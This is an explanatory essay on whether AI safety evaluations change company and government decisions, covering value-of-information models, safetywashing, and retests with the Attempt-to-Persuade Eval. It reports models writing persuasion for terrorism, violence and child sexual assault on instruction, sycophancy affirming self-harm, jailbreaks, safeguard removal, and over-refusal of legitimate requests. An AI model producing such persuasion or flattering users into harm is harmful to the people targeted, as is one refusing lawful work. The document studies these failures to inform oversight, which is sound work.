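# Whether AI evaluations change what companies and governments do, and how this depends on the harm tested

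## What evaluations measure and what counts as impact

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or what it will do when asked. Companies evaluate their own models before release and report the results in a system card, a document published with the model. Governments, universities and independent research groups also run tests. The subjects range from biological weapons, terrorism and child abuse to bias and factual error. An evaluation has an impact if it leads to a change in a model, a release, a company rule or a public policy that would not have happened without it.

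The second condition is hard to check, as a case involving Google shows. In 2025 researchers from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and several universities instructed chatbots to persuade a simulated user of various statements, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced arguments for joining the jihadist group ISIS. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers told Google, which quickly started work on the problem, and that the compliance rate on extreme topics was over 50 percentage points lower in a later version of Gemini 2.5. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that the next generation, Gemini 3 Pro, complied with almost every such request and did worse than its predecessor. Google may have fixed the fault and then lost the fix, or the rate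 may rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with any test.

### Capability, willingness and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures how well a model can perform a task. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's output, such as a set of exam questions on virology, from tests of what people manage to do with that output, such as an uplift study. In an uplift study, some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it. The difference between their results is the uplift, meaning the help the model gives beyond what a person could find anyway. Both kinds of test are proxies, since nobody carries out a real biological attack to test a model. Differences between participants also make the results harder to interpret. CSET cites a RAND study of January 2024 in which the participants' own expertise made more difference to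 a simulated attack plan than access to a language model did. The models in that study are long out of date, but the difficulty remains, and a company can use it to dispute what a bad capability score means.

Willingness, which researchers usually call propensity, is a model's tendency to do something when it has the chance or is instructed to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues for the distinction between dangerous abilities and the tendency to use them. According to CSET, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI counts both capabilities and propensities as sources of risk.

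How often a model manipulates people is a poor measure of how effectively it does so. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push one side. Others read a set of cards that favored the same side. In one version, the instructions told the model to use manipulative techniques; in another, they gave it only a covert goal. The researchers counted the manipulative cues in the model's messages and measured how far participants' beliefs and choices moved. The number of cues did not consistently predict the size of the change.

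*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the difference between capability and propensity mathematically. In the standard theory of test scores, a system with ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve and a sets its steepness, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescales the product, so success is likely only when the tendency θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Across the models tested, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

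Refusal, when a model declines a request, fits the second pattern. A model that refuses too little helps attackers, but one that refuses too much is no use to a historian of terrorism or a content moderator. A company whose model tests as too willing to help with harmful requests therefore has to decide how much it should refuse, and can end up making it refuse legitimate requests too.

Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections hold when someone tries to get past them. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. The AI Security Institute is the British government body that tests advanced models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers safeguards that stop users from drawing harmful behaviour out of a system, safeguards that keep dangerous users from accessing it, and maintenance that keeps both working. The institute recommends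 regular retesting because new jailbreaks keep appearing, so a model that passed at release can later fail even if it hasn't changed. For the Gemini result, by contrast, the researchers gave the model an instruction without using a jailbreak, and it complied.

### Before and after safeguards

A developer can test a model before or after adding safeguards, and the two tests measure different things. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety measures, which refuses nothing. Testing it estimates the harm an attacker could do with unrestricted access, whether through a jailbreak, a corrupt employee or theft of the model. Testing the finished product estimates what an attacker can get through normal access.

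The first estimate matters most for an open-weight model, which the developer publishes as a file that anyone can run and alter. Anyone with the file can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it, so the model's ability before safeguards is close to the ability the public receives.

Bowen and colleagues combine the two results into four cases.

| Dangerous ability before safeguards | Refusal of dangerous requests afterwards | Implication for release |
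|---|---|---|
| Not found | Consistent | Access through the company's servers and open-weight release both look safe |
| Not found | Weak | Release may be safe, but safeguards need work before a more capable model |
| Found | Consistent | Access through the company's servers, with restrictions; no open-weight release |
| Found | Weak | No release until the safeguards improve |

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) show how test results could inform a release decision. They gave four models of the time about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, as a stand-in for testing the unprotected versions, which they could not obtain, and then 39 openly dangerous chemistry requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75% on the questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15%. If the limit on the chemistry questions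 is 60%, GPT-4o should not be on sale without better safeguards, while o1 may be acceptable if it runs only on the company's own servers. If the limit is 80%, all the models might be fit for release, and GPT-4o's compliance is only a weakness to fix before its successor is released. Bowen and colleagues stress that these limits are arbitrary, and 39 requests is a small sample. But the exercise shows that a score cannot settle a decision until someone has chosen a limit. Companies that choose one in advance call it a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have promised to add safeguards or halt release.

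A company may need only one sound argument that a model is safe, either that it lacks the ability to cause harm or that it reliably refuses to. Bowen and colleagues argue that testing refusals is still useful for planning when the model lacks the ability, because weak refusals become dangerous once ability grows. The two tests also inform different decisions. Bad results with safeguards in place mostly mean that the safeguards need repair, while bad results without them bear on whether to release the model at all, and to whom, which is a far more expensive decision for the company.

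A single documented failure proves that the failure can happen, but good results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, because testers rarely find everything a model can do.

### A scale of consequences

A company's mildest response to a bad result is to acknowledge it, by thanking the researchers or telling a journalist that it takes safety seriously. This is not yet impact by the definition above, because the product has not changed.

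The next level of impact is a fix. Fixing the current model protects the people using it now, while fixing only the next model leaves them exposed until they switch and is easier for the company to fold into work it had already planned. A delayed or restricted release goes further, because the company gives up revenue by holding a model back or offering it only to selected customers. Withdrawing a product already on the market loses the company more money and causes it more embarrassment. The highest level is a new company rule or a law, which can bind models that nobody has yet tested.

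The steps are ordered by cost and reach, which is only a rough guide to how much good each one does. A prompt fix may prevent more harm than a statute that takes effect in three years. Some of the middle steps aren't available for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can correct the next version and take down the download page, but existing copies keep working.

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define impact more broadly, as changes to the audited system, the audited organisation or its institutional setting that result directly from the audit. They count fines, product recalls, redesigns, bans and press coverage of a neglected harm. Even so, they concluded from a review of 341 academic papers and the work of journalists, regulators, law firms and campaigners that only a subset of audits achieved the desired accountability.

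A company can take a long time to fix a fault it knows about, even when it has every reason to act. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company whose own evaluation programme produced findings every two weeks for five months, during which the company changed its live system three times. Fixing faults, rather than finding them, may have been the bottleneck, but the record would look the same if the company routinely combined many changes into each update.

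### Changes that follow a test and changes that result from it

Showing that a test caused a change requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the test. The British government's guide *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)*, updated in May 2026, explains how to build one for public policies, and the same logic applies to AI evaluations. The strongest method assigns people or groups to a policy at random and compares them with those left out. Comparisons with a well-matched group, or with a group whose results had long moved in parallel, are nearly as strong. The weakest method compares a single group before and after the policy, with no comparison group, and it is least reliable when there is only one measurement before and one after. The guide makes an exception for cases where the policy is the only plausible explanation for the change, but it considers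 these rare.

Most claims about the impact of AI evaluations are of this weakest kind. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a newsletter to supporters, FAR.AI wrote that its testing of GPT-5 and its disclosure of the persuasion results led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. The claim about the persuasion results has some support, since Google responded quickly and had a motive to act because some of the outputs broke its own policies. But FAR.AI had told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and persuasion attempts fell at all three. Without an uninformed company for comparison, the effect of disclosure can't be separated from a general improvement in safety training across the industry. Kowal and colleagues also looked back over a year of Gemini Pro versions and found that the rate of harmful persuasion varied widely from one version to the next without any trend, so a single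 fall could be part of that variation. The disclosure probably had some effect on Google's work, but nobody outside Google can tell how much of the drop it explains.

In principle, a research group could measure an evaluation's impact better by picking half of the failing topics at random, reporting those first, and comparing the two halves in the next release. This is the best design, but it is hardest to use for the gravest harms, because few people would defend withholding the other half if it concerned mass murder or the abuse of children. A competent fix for the reported topics would also improve the unreported ones, which would hide some of the effect of reporting.

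The remaining evidence is circumstantial and varies in quality. A dated statement in which a company gives the test as its reason is stronger evidence than a coincidence of timing, though a company may also credit outsiders for work it had already begun. If a company changes the behaviour that researchers reported but leaves similar behaviour alone, that suggests their report caused the change. The strongest evidence comes from commitments made beforehand. If a company has written down that a certain score will halt a release, and it halts the release after getting that score, other explanations are much less likely. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that an evaluation's report, or a plan registered in advance, name the decisions that the results will inform and the outcomes that would trigger a redesign or stop a launch.

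Counting visible changes can also understate the impact of evaluations. If a test leads a company to fix a fault before launch, the public doesn't see the change, so the count misses it.

### How harm domains differ

A harm domain is the kind of harm a test is about. Discussions of AI and extremism tend to conflate several domains. Attack-planning help is practical assistance in carrying out an attack. Terrorism promotion is content that praises terrorism, recruits for it or urges people to commit it. The leading models of 2025 treated the two differently. According to Kowal and colleagues, the models refused nearly every direct request for help with a crime, but many complied when asked to persuade someone else to commit one.

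Attack planning and promotion also call for different tests. Planning an attack takes knowledge that a model may lack, so the relevant tests measure capability and uplift. Every current chatbot can write the fluent prose that promotion requires, so it is most informative to test whether a model is willing to write it. Researchers also cannot ethically try recruitment appeals on real people to see which succeed. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) therefore count persuasion attempts, whether or not they work. They define an attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions.

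By that definition, an essay in favour of a lower voting age is also a persuasion attempt. Persuasion on contested politics is an ordinary part of public life, and a model that writes such an essay on request may be working as its makers intended. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by method: rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that a person can examine, while manipulation bypasses the person's ability to reason. This distinction works for tax policy but less well for terrorism, because a calm and orderly case for a massacre would still be objectionable for its aim. Kowal and colleagues instead sort 600 statements by topic into six equal groups: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, attempts to undermine human control of AI, and acts that they call non-controversially harmful.

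That last group is named for agreement, but harm domains also differ in severity and illegality. The group includes both an assault on a passer-by and mass murder. Whether a harm is illegal does not reliably correspond to how severe it is or how much people agree about it. Nobody defends factual error, yet it is usually minor and lawful. Bias in a hiring tool can break the law even while experts disagree about which measure of fairness should apply. Sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, is not a crime and sounds trivial, but according to the *Singapore Consensus*, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed it in GPT-4o in April 2025, and the model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Even with terrorism, the law only partly corresponds to the other two properties, since some countries punish praise of it that others protect as speech.

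Recruitment for ISIS is a severe harm that almost everyone condemns and many countries outlaw, so it is a poor case for learning which of these features companies respond to. If Google fixes a model that writes ISIS recruitment appeals sooner than one that writes biased job advertisements, the reason may be the possible deaths, a scandal in which nobody would defend the company, or the risk of prosecution. Harms with only some of these features are more informative, such as sycophancy that is lawful but leads to injury, or discrimination that is illegal but disputed.

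## Why a test result would change a decision, and why the harm matters

Whether a bad result changes anything depends on what the developer would have done without it. Decision theorists capture this with the value of information. Suppose a developer must choose between releasing a model as it is and fixing it first, and can run a test before choosing. The test is worth the expected loss under the best choice made without it, minus the expected loss when the developer can choose after seeing the result. Write a for the action, θ for the true condition of the model, L for the loss and s for the test result. Then the value is

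V = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − Eₛ[ minₐ E[L(a, θ) | s] ].

In the first term the developer picks one action to cover every possibility, while in the second it can pick a different action for each result.

A test result that cannot change a decision is worth nothing, according to *Value-of-Information*, a teaching slide from Stanford University. *Reliability of AI Agents* applies this idea to a company that monitors a product already in use. If the company has no capacity for repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, testing does not reduce its losses from faults, and it loses whatever it spends on testing. If there are two weak points and the company can repair only one, it gains by knowing which is worse. A company that could repair everything at no cost would gain nothing from testing, because it would repair everything anyway.

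These values are upper limits on what a test result can achieve. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as the reduction in expected loss if the recipient uses it optimally, but people often give a signal too much or too little weight.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model has a 20% chance of misbehaving in some way, a fix costs 10 and prevents all the resulting loss, and the test is always correct.

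| Cost if the model misbehaves | Best choice without the test | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Leave it | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 30 | Leave it | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | Fix it | 10 | 2 | 8 |

If misbehaviour costs 8, nobody would pay 10 to prevent it, even after a bad test result. If it costs 30, an untested model carries an expected loss of 6, which is less than the price of the fix, so the developer leaves it alone. With a test, the developer fixes the model only if the result is bad, paying 10 in one case out of five. That averages 2, which is 4 less than the expected loss without a test. If misbehaviour costs 100, the expected loss is 20, so the developer would fix the model even without a test. The test then only avoids needless fixes in the four cases out of five where the model is fine, which saves an average of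 8.

More generally, let p be the chance of misbehaviour, H the harm and c the cost of the fix. The test is worth nothing when H is below c, p(H − c) when H is between c and c/p, and (1 − p)c when H is higher. With c = 10 and p = 0.2, the test's value rises from 0 to 8 as the harm goes from 10 to 50, then stays at 8 for any greater harm.

Greater severity therefore raises the stakes, but it doesn't always mean that the test caused the change. An outsider who sees a bad result followed by a fix would credit the test at both 30 and 100, but would be right only at 30. At 100, the test changes the decision only when a good result leads the developer to leave out the fix, which an outsider is unlikely to notice.

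Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to strengthen its protections against chemical and biological misuse seems to fit the third row. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later redesign of the company's safety policy, writes in a February 2026 essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The tests may still have affected the decision, since more reassuring results might have let the company delay the expense.

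A developer can sensibly do nothing about a trivial fault, however many bad test results it produces. For this reason, *From More to Better* (2026) recommends giving each evaluation a clear role. A test of how well a coding assistant handles one debugging task can guide engineers without affecting the launch, while a rare but damaging failure may be enough to block a launch even if average quality has improved.

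### Tests that miss things

Real tests are imperfect, and this matters most for the most serious harms. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the test catches only half of the bad models and never raises a false alarm. The test is then worth 2 at a harm of 30, half as much as before, and nothing at a harm of 100. At 100, a clean result lowers the chance of misbehaviour from 20% to about 11%, which leaves an expected loss of about 11. That is more than the cost of the fix, so the developer applies the fix whatever the result. For a clean result to change the decision, the test would have to catch more than 56% of bad models at a harm of 100, and about 96% at a harm of 1,000.

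Evaluations of dangerous capabilities fall short of that standard. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that they give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so developers know that their protections must cover more than the tests found, but not how much more. To rule out misuse, testers would have to be better than any attacker at finding ways to use the model.

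Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe mathematically the gap between how dangerous an AI model is and how dangerous tests have shown it to be. They place all dangers on a single scale and assume that testers report the highest level they have detected. If r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u, and the AI model's true level y is above a threshold y*, the chance that testers have not yet detected the crossing is exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y. That chance is close to one just after the crossing and shrinks as the AI model becomes more dangerous or as testers add better tests in that range. Estimates are therefore too low and warnings come late. They add that competition between AI companies can leave testing short of resources or stop companies from acting on a good estimate. The analysis is theoretical, so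 it identifies ways testing can fail but does not measure how often it does.

### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumed the developer bears the whole loss, but most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people. Suppose a fault would cause a loss of 100 to the public and 8 to the developer. If the developer counts only its own loss, it is in the first row of the table and won't fix the fault even after a perfect test. A fine or a lawsuit can move the developer to a lower row by making it pay for more of the harm.

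Publicity can also change a decision. The value of information measures only what a test teaches the decision-maker, but publishing the result can also increase the company's loss from inaction, because customers and journalists can see that it hasn't fixed the fault. An outside test can therefore affect what the company does even if the company already knew about the fault. This effect is probably stronger when a model promotes terrorism than when it makes a factual error equally often, because a newspaper can explain the terrorism failure in one sentence.

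A test result can also hurt the company that has it if other people can see it. Free information never harms a lone decision-maker, who can ignore it. But a company that records a dangerous result may owe its board or a regulator an expensive response, which gives it a reason to avoid the test or interpret the result generously. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), policy proposals of the time let companies choose which evaluations to run and did not ensure that the results led to action to keep unsafe products off the market.

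The calculation also assumes that everyone recognises a bad result. Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, calls the usual situation a rabbit-duck problem, after the drawing that looks like either animal. When testers report that a model did something alarming under certain conditions, people who were already worried see a dangerous ability, while people who were not point out that the testers set up the conditions. Both have a point. A model often gains a dangerous ability just by becoming more capable in general, but users also give models bad instructions, so it is still worrying if one bad prompt could lead a model to cause serious harm.

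The two camps could settle much of this before the test. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend that designers start with the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried only about insiders, meaning developers who already work at the sites. Insiders already know how to program and do not need to research the target from outside, so those abilities are irrelevant to the decision. The relevant ability is helping an insider move from one machine to another without detection, and the designers can set a threshold for that. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold that is easy to measure, clearly connected to the threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a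 model has crossed it. They want arguments about the threshold to happen at the design stage, because disputes are far more damaging once the results are in.

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a company that commits to a capability threshold accepts a condition for going ahead with a risky activity. Karnofsky calls such commitments forcing functions, because a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own standard. He believes Anthropic's written policy made its models more resistant to jailbreaks in a few dangerous subjects, partly because the policy got busy people in many departments to cooperate. He is an insider who worked on the policy, though he also criticises it at length.

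One of his criticisms is that when crossing a threshold triggers burdensome measures, this can distort the judgment of whether a model has crossed it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Freund explain that crossing the higher thresholds in the company's old policy would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare them crossed. Karnofsky also describes a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low, but nobody can show convincingly that it is high. A company that stopped work in that zone would look to many people as if it were raising a false alarm. Severe harms with little direct evidence, such as biological attacks, are especially likely to fall in this zone.

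The downsides of a fix include the legitimate requests that the model will then refuse. In the invented example, raising the downsides from 10 to 40 makes a harm of 30 not worth fixing even after a bad result. They are large for extremist propaganda, which historians, journalists and content moderators all handle in their work. Fewer people have a lawful need for detailed help with biological weapons, but Karnofsky reports that even there Anthropic's filters block harmless requests and customers ask for exemptions. According to Gekker and colleagues, an overly strict test may also lead people to distrust the evaluation when a real danger appears.

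Fixing factual errors can cost a company almost nothing, or even make it money, because customers pay for accuracy. The company will therefore work on accuracy whatever an outside evaluation finds. Accuracy may then improve faster than behaviour in some areas where the harm is more serious, even if tests contribute little to the improvement.

Finally, the calculation holds only if people believe the result. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists conflicts of interest among the main difficulties when companies assess their own models, alongside the specialised information and skill the work demands. The company usually knows its model best but also has the most to gain from a good result. If readers assume the company would have published a reassuring result whether or not the model was safe, they have no reason to change their minds when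 it publishes one.

### Safetywashing

A good result can mislead even if the test was honest. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues use the title term to mean presenting a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety. They gave a set of chat models standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, combined the scores into a single measure of capability, and ranked the models by it. They then compared this ranking with the models' rankings on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean the models ranked in exactly the same order on a safety test as on the capability measure.

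Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had an 81% correlation with general ability, and scores on a test of everyday moral knowledge had an 82% correlation. A company that trained a larger model would have improved on both without any work on safety. The correlations for three bias tests were 33%, 29% and −37%, so a better score on them probably reflects something other than general ability. The correlation for sycophancy was −67%, meaning more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

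These figures come from models of 2024 and earlier and may have changed since, but the method still helps in judging whether a test had an effect. A rise in scores on a test that closely tracks capability is poor evidence that the test changed anything, because the next model would probably have scored higher anyway. An improvement on sycophancy is more likely to reflect deliberate work, because it went against the trend among those models. Tests on the same subject can differ in how closely they track capability. Another version of one of the bias tests had a 77% correlation with capability, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting it as a measure of safety. A test with a low correlation may still be a poor measure of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant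 shortcomings, including in how well the tests represent the harms they are meant to measure.

### Whether alarming results lose their force

Critics also use "safetywashing" more broadly, to mean that testing makes a company look responsible without constraining it. Leicht, who supports evaluations as a policy tool, made a version of this argument around the start of 2025, saying that alarming results benefit several of the people involved. They attract press coverage, and a model that misbehaves 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves 50% of the time. Developers benefit too, because a warning that a model could help with cyberattacks also advertises how powerful it is.

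The models then go on sale. When Leicht wrote, no jurisdiction required a new model to achieve a particular test result before release, and testers seldom recommended for or against releasing one. He thinks the results only show where the technology is heading, so presenting them dramatically overstates the danger and will make testers less credible when they have something worse to report. If the results did show serious danger now, he argues, testers should be calling for a halt. He imagines a later debate in which opponents of regulation recall that testers worried about OpenAI's o1, that OpenAI released it anyway, and that no harm followed.

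The value-of-information model supports part of this argument. If testers raise the alarm about every new model, officials can't use the alarm to tell dangerous models from safe ones. But Leicht is forecasting how officials will react, and he gives no case in which a government dismissed a result because of earlier false alarms. He proposes that someone, not necessarily the tester, attach a recommendation to each set of results, ranging from no release to unrestricted release. Testers would also make clear whether a finding concerns the present model or future ones.

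Leicht is also concerned that many prominent testing organisations share funders with the policy groups that campaign for evaluations, so opponents can accuse the campaigners of finding work for their friends. Such funding is common in the field. For example, the sponsors of RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both large donors to AI safety work. Leicht would separate the companies that carry out tests from the groups that argue for making tests compulsory.

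An adviser to the campaign group ControlAI goes further in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* and argues that outside testers depend on the companies they test. The companies decide whether and when testers get access to a model, and what they may disclose. The essay quotes the head of METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as saying that confidentiality agreements had left it without formal authority to alert anyone to a concern. The adviser also objects that testing shifts the burden of proof, because companies may carry on until somebody demonstrates a danger, when they should have to demonstrate safety first. The essay adds that, as far as the writer knows, no model was ever blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment. That claim is now out of date, because companies have restricted some releases over dangerous capabilities. The point about dependence still holds,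 since a company can restrict a release without giving outside testers any power over the decision.

Several commenters on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* disputed the argument. One wrote that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting AI laws passed, and listed laws in the European Union, California, New York and elsewhere, but did not trace any of them to a particular test result. Others argued that lawmakers find it hard to require a test that does not yet exist, but if working tests and experienced testers are available, a law only has to make their use compulsory. On this view, an evaluation that changed nothing at the time can still have an effect years later, and that effect would be very hard to detect.

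In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk given in Washington, Kevin Wei (2025), who works on evaluations at the research organisation RAND, argues that testers who want to influence policy should design their tests around what policymakers care about and can do. That may mean testing an ability that is not the most worrying in itself, because it relates to an existing concern and to a policy instrument such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention. Testers then choose how realistic to make the test, given their budget. Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest, followed by open-ended questions, long tasks with many steps, and uplift studies. Wei also advises testers to present the result in a form that a busy official can absorb in a minute, with an explanation of the risk and a proposed response.

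Wei shares some of Leicht's concern about habituation. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, officials may never react to a total increase that would have alarmed them had it come all at once. Comparing each result with a fixed threshold helps prevent this. PauseAI's *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* proposes the most extreme version, in which governments would agree on red lines, such as a model's ability to copy itself, and halt development worldwide once tests showed a model entering the danger zone.

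David Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* defends testing on broader grounds, arguing that even a bad evaluation gives some information to people who understand what it measured. That is true, but in decision theory information has value only if it could change what somebody does, and Wei's advice aims to bring about that change. The advice is plausible, though Wei names no evaluation that changed a policy. It also favours some harms over others. Governments already have treaties, criminal laws and specialised agencies for biological weapons and terrorism, so a tester can point to a response that officials have the power to make. A tester who finds that a chatbot flatters its users may first have to persuade officials that the problem is theirs to solve.

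## Retesting models on persuasion towards violence and terrorism

Researchers can use theory to work out when a test result should change a decision. To find out whether it did, they need to repeat the test on successive models from the same company, before and after the company learned the result. FAR.AI came close to this with the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval (APE), the test behind the Gemini results described earlier. It ran APE on three versions of one Google model, told three companies what it had found, and tested those companies' newer models in early 2026.

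### How the test works

OpenAI's o1 model wrote the statements for five of APE's six categories, and Kowal and colleagues checked them by hand. The sixth category contains statements urging acts that almost everyone condemns. Most models refuse to write these, so the researchers used a model whose safeguards they had removed. The category has 20 statements each on physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors and torture of innocent people.

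The model under test is instructed to persuade a user of one statement as effectively as it can, in what the instruction describes as a research study on persuasion. A second model, GPT-4o in the published runs, plays the user. The user's initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100, so the tested model always argues with someone who disagrees. GPT-4o also separately judges whether each message attempts to persuade the user, however badly. There is also a check for outright refusals.

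Each reply therefore counts as an attempt, a refusal, or neither. Alibaba's Qwen3-32b often gave replies that were neither, such as recommending that people study a crime to prevent it. A tester who counted only refusals would have marked those replies as failures. Conversations last three rounds, but the main results come from the first reply. In longer conversations, attempts became rarer as the discussion drifted off topic.

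To check the judge, three researchers labelled a sample of messages themselves. The judge agreed with their majority view 84% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.66 means the judge achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance, and it implies a chance agreement of about 53%. On the harmful statements alone, agreement was 77% and kappa was 0.55. The sample left out refusals because they are easy to label, so the judge's error rate over all replies is probably lower. The judge's errors matter much more for a model that often gives evasive answers than for one that nearly always refuses.

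The judge could not reliably grade the intensity of a model's persuasion attempts. When the researchers told models to persuade at a set intensity out of 100, the judge estimated that number correctly about 2% of the time. The researchers therefore kept to a yes-or-no score, which counts a half-hearted paragraph the same as a skilled appeal.

### Why it counts attempts

There are reasons besides ethics to count attempts. Language models are poor stand-ins for people, so changing a simulated user's mind is weak evidence that the same appeal would persuade a real person. Kowal and colleagues add that an appeal that fails with one listener could still persuade another who is lonelier or angrier. A chatbot can also write to many people cheaply. For example, if a hypothetical appeal persuaded only one reader in 10,000, a million messages would still win 100 recruits.

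Because of this choice, a bad score shows that a model will write the material on instruction, but not that the material would persuade anyone. Such a model is still useful to somebody who wants propaganda in bulk. But a company that thinks its model adds little to what propagandists can already write could accept the score and still dispute its importance.

The score also does not show whether a chatbot would urge violence on a user without being told to. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) adapts APE to test this by removing the instruction to persuade, but it covers only Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works with governments and technology companies against extremist content, has tested how 11 chatbots respond to people who may be drifting towards violence, according to The Wayfinder's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*.

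### The gap between helping and persuading

GPT-4o refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the harmful acts, but when they told it to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried on 59 of the 100 statements. The exact rate is uncertain because the margin of error with 100 statements is about 10 points either way, and other tables in the paper list rates as high as about 69% for GPT-4o. Still, the difference between the two kinds of request is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

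Every model argued for all the harmless facts and opinions, but results varied widely on the harmful statements. GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash complied most of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro more often than not, and Claude Opus 4 about 30% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B refused almost everything. Anthropic described Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in a single system card and applied the same written principles to both, so company policy alone can't explain the difference between these two models.

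Kowal and colleagues compared the results with the companies' published rules. Google's guidelines ruled out content that incites violence, Anthropic's principles required its models not to encourage illegal or violent behaviour, and OpenAI's specification banned sexual content involving minors. These rules were clear enough for each company to recognise the worst results as faults by its own standards. This avoids the dispute Leicht describes over what counts as a bad result, which makes APE a favourable case for finding impact.

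The most likely reason for the gap is that companies had trained and tested their models mainly on requests for help. Kowal and colleagues say in their August 2025 announcement that tests of refusal had largely overlooked incitement and radicalisation. If so, the gap is some evidence that evaluations shape models, because models behaved well only where companies routinely tested them. But companies may have neglected persuasion in both training and testing because they thought it less dangerous than giving instructions.

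Better refusals protect only against people who use a model with its safeguards in place. When the researchers removed the safeguards from a copy of GPT-4o, the copy refused 0 to 3% of the time across the harmful subcategories, compared with 10 to 40% for the original.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro before and after disclosure

Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro twice while Kowal and colleagues were building APE, which allowed an unplanned before-and-after comparison. They tested the preview versions dated 25 March and 6 May 2025, and on 4 August they tested the full release of 17 June. The May version had a very high attempt rate on the harmful statements, and the researchers told Google after seeing its results. The June version's attempt rate was about 50 percentage points lower on both physical violence and sexual assault of minors. The researchers present this drop as partly the result of their work.

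Each subcategory has only 20 statements, so chance deserves a check. Suppose the attempt rate fell from 80% to 30%. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n statements, is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

With p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.3 and n = 20, the square root is about 0.136 and the margin about 27 points, so the true fall would lie between 23 and 77 points. The researchers gave both versions the same statements, which probably makes the real margin narrower. They also singled out two of the five subcategories, which would exaggerate the typical fall if they chose those with the biggest drops. Even so, luck in the choice of statements is unlikely to explain a drop of 50 points.

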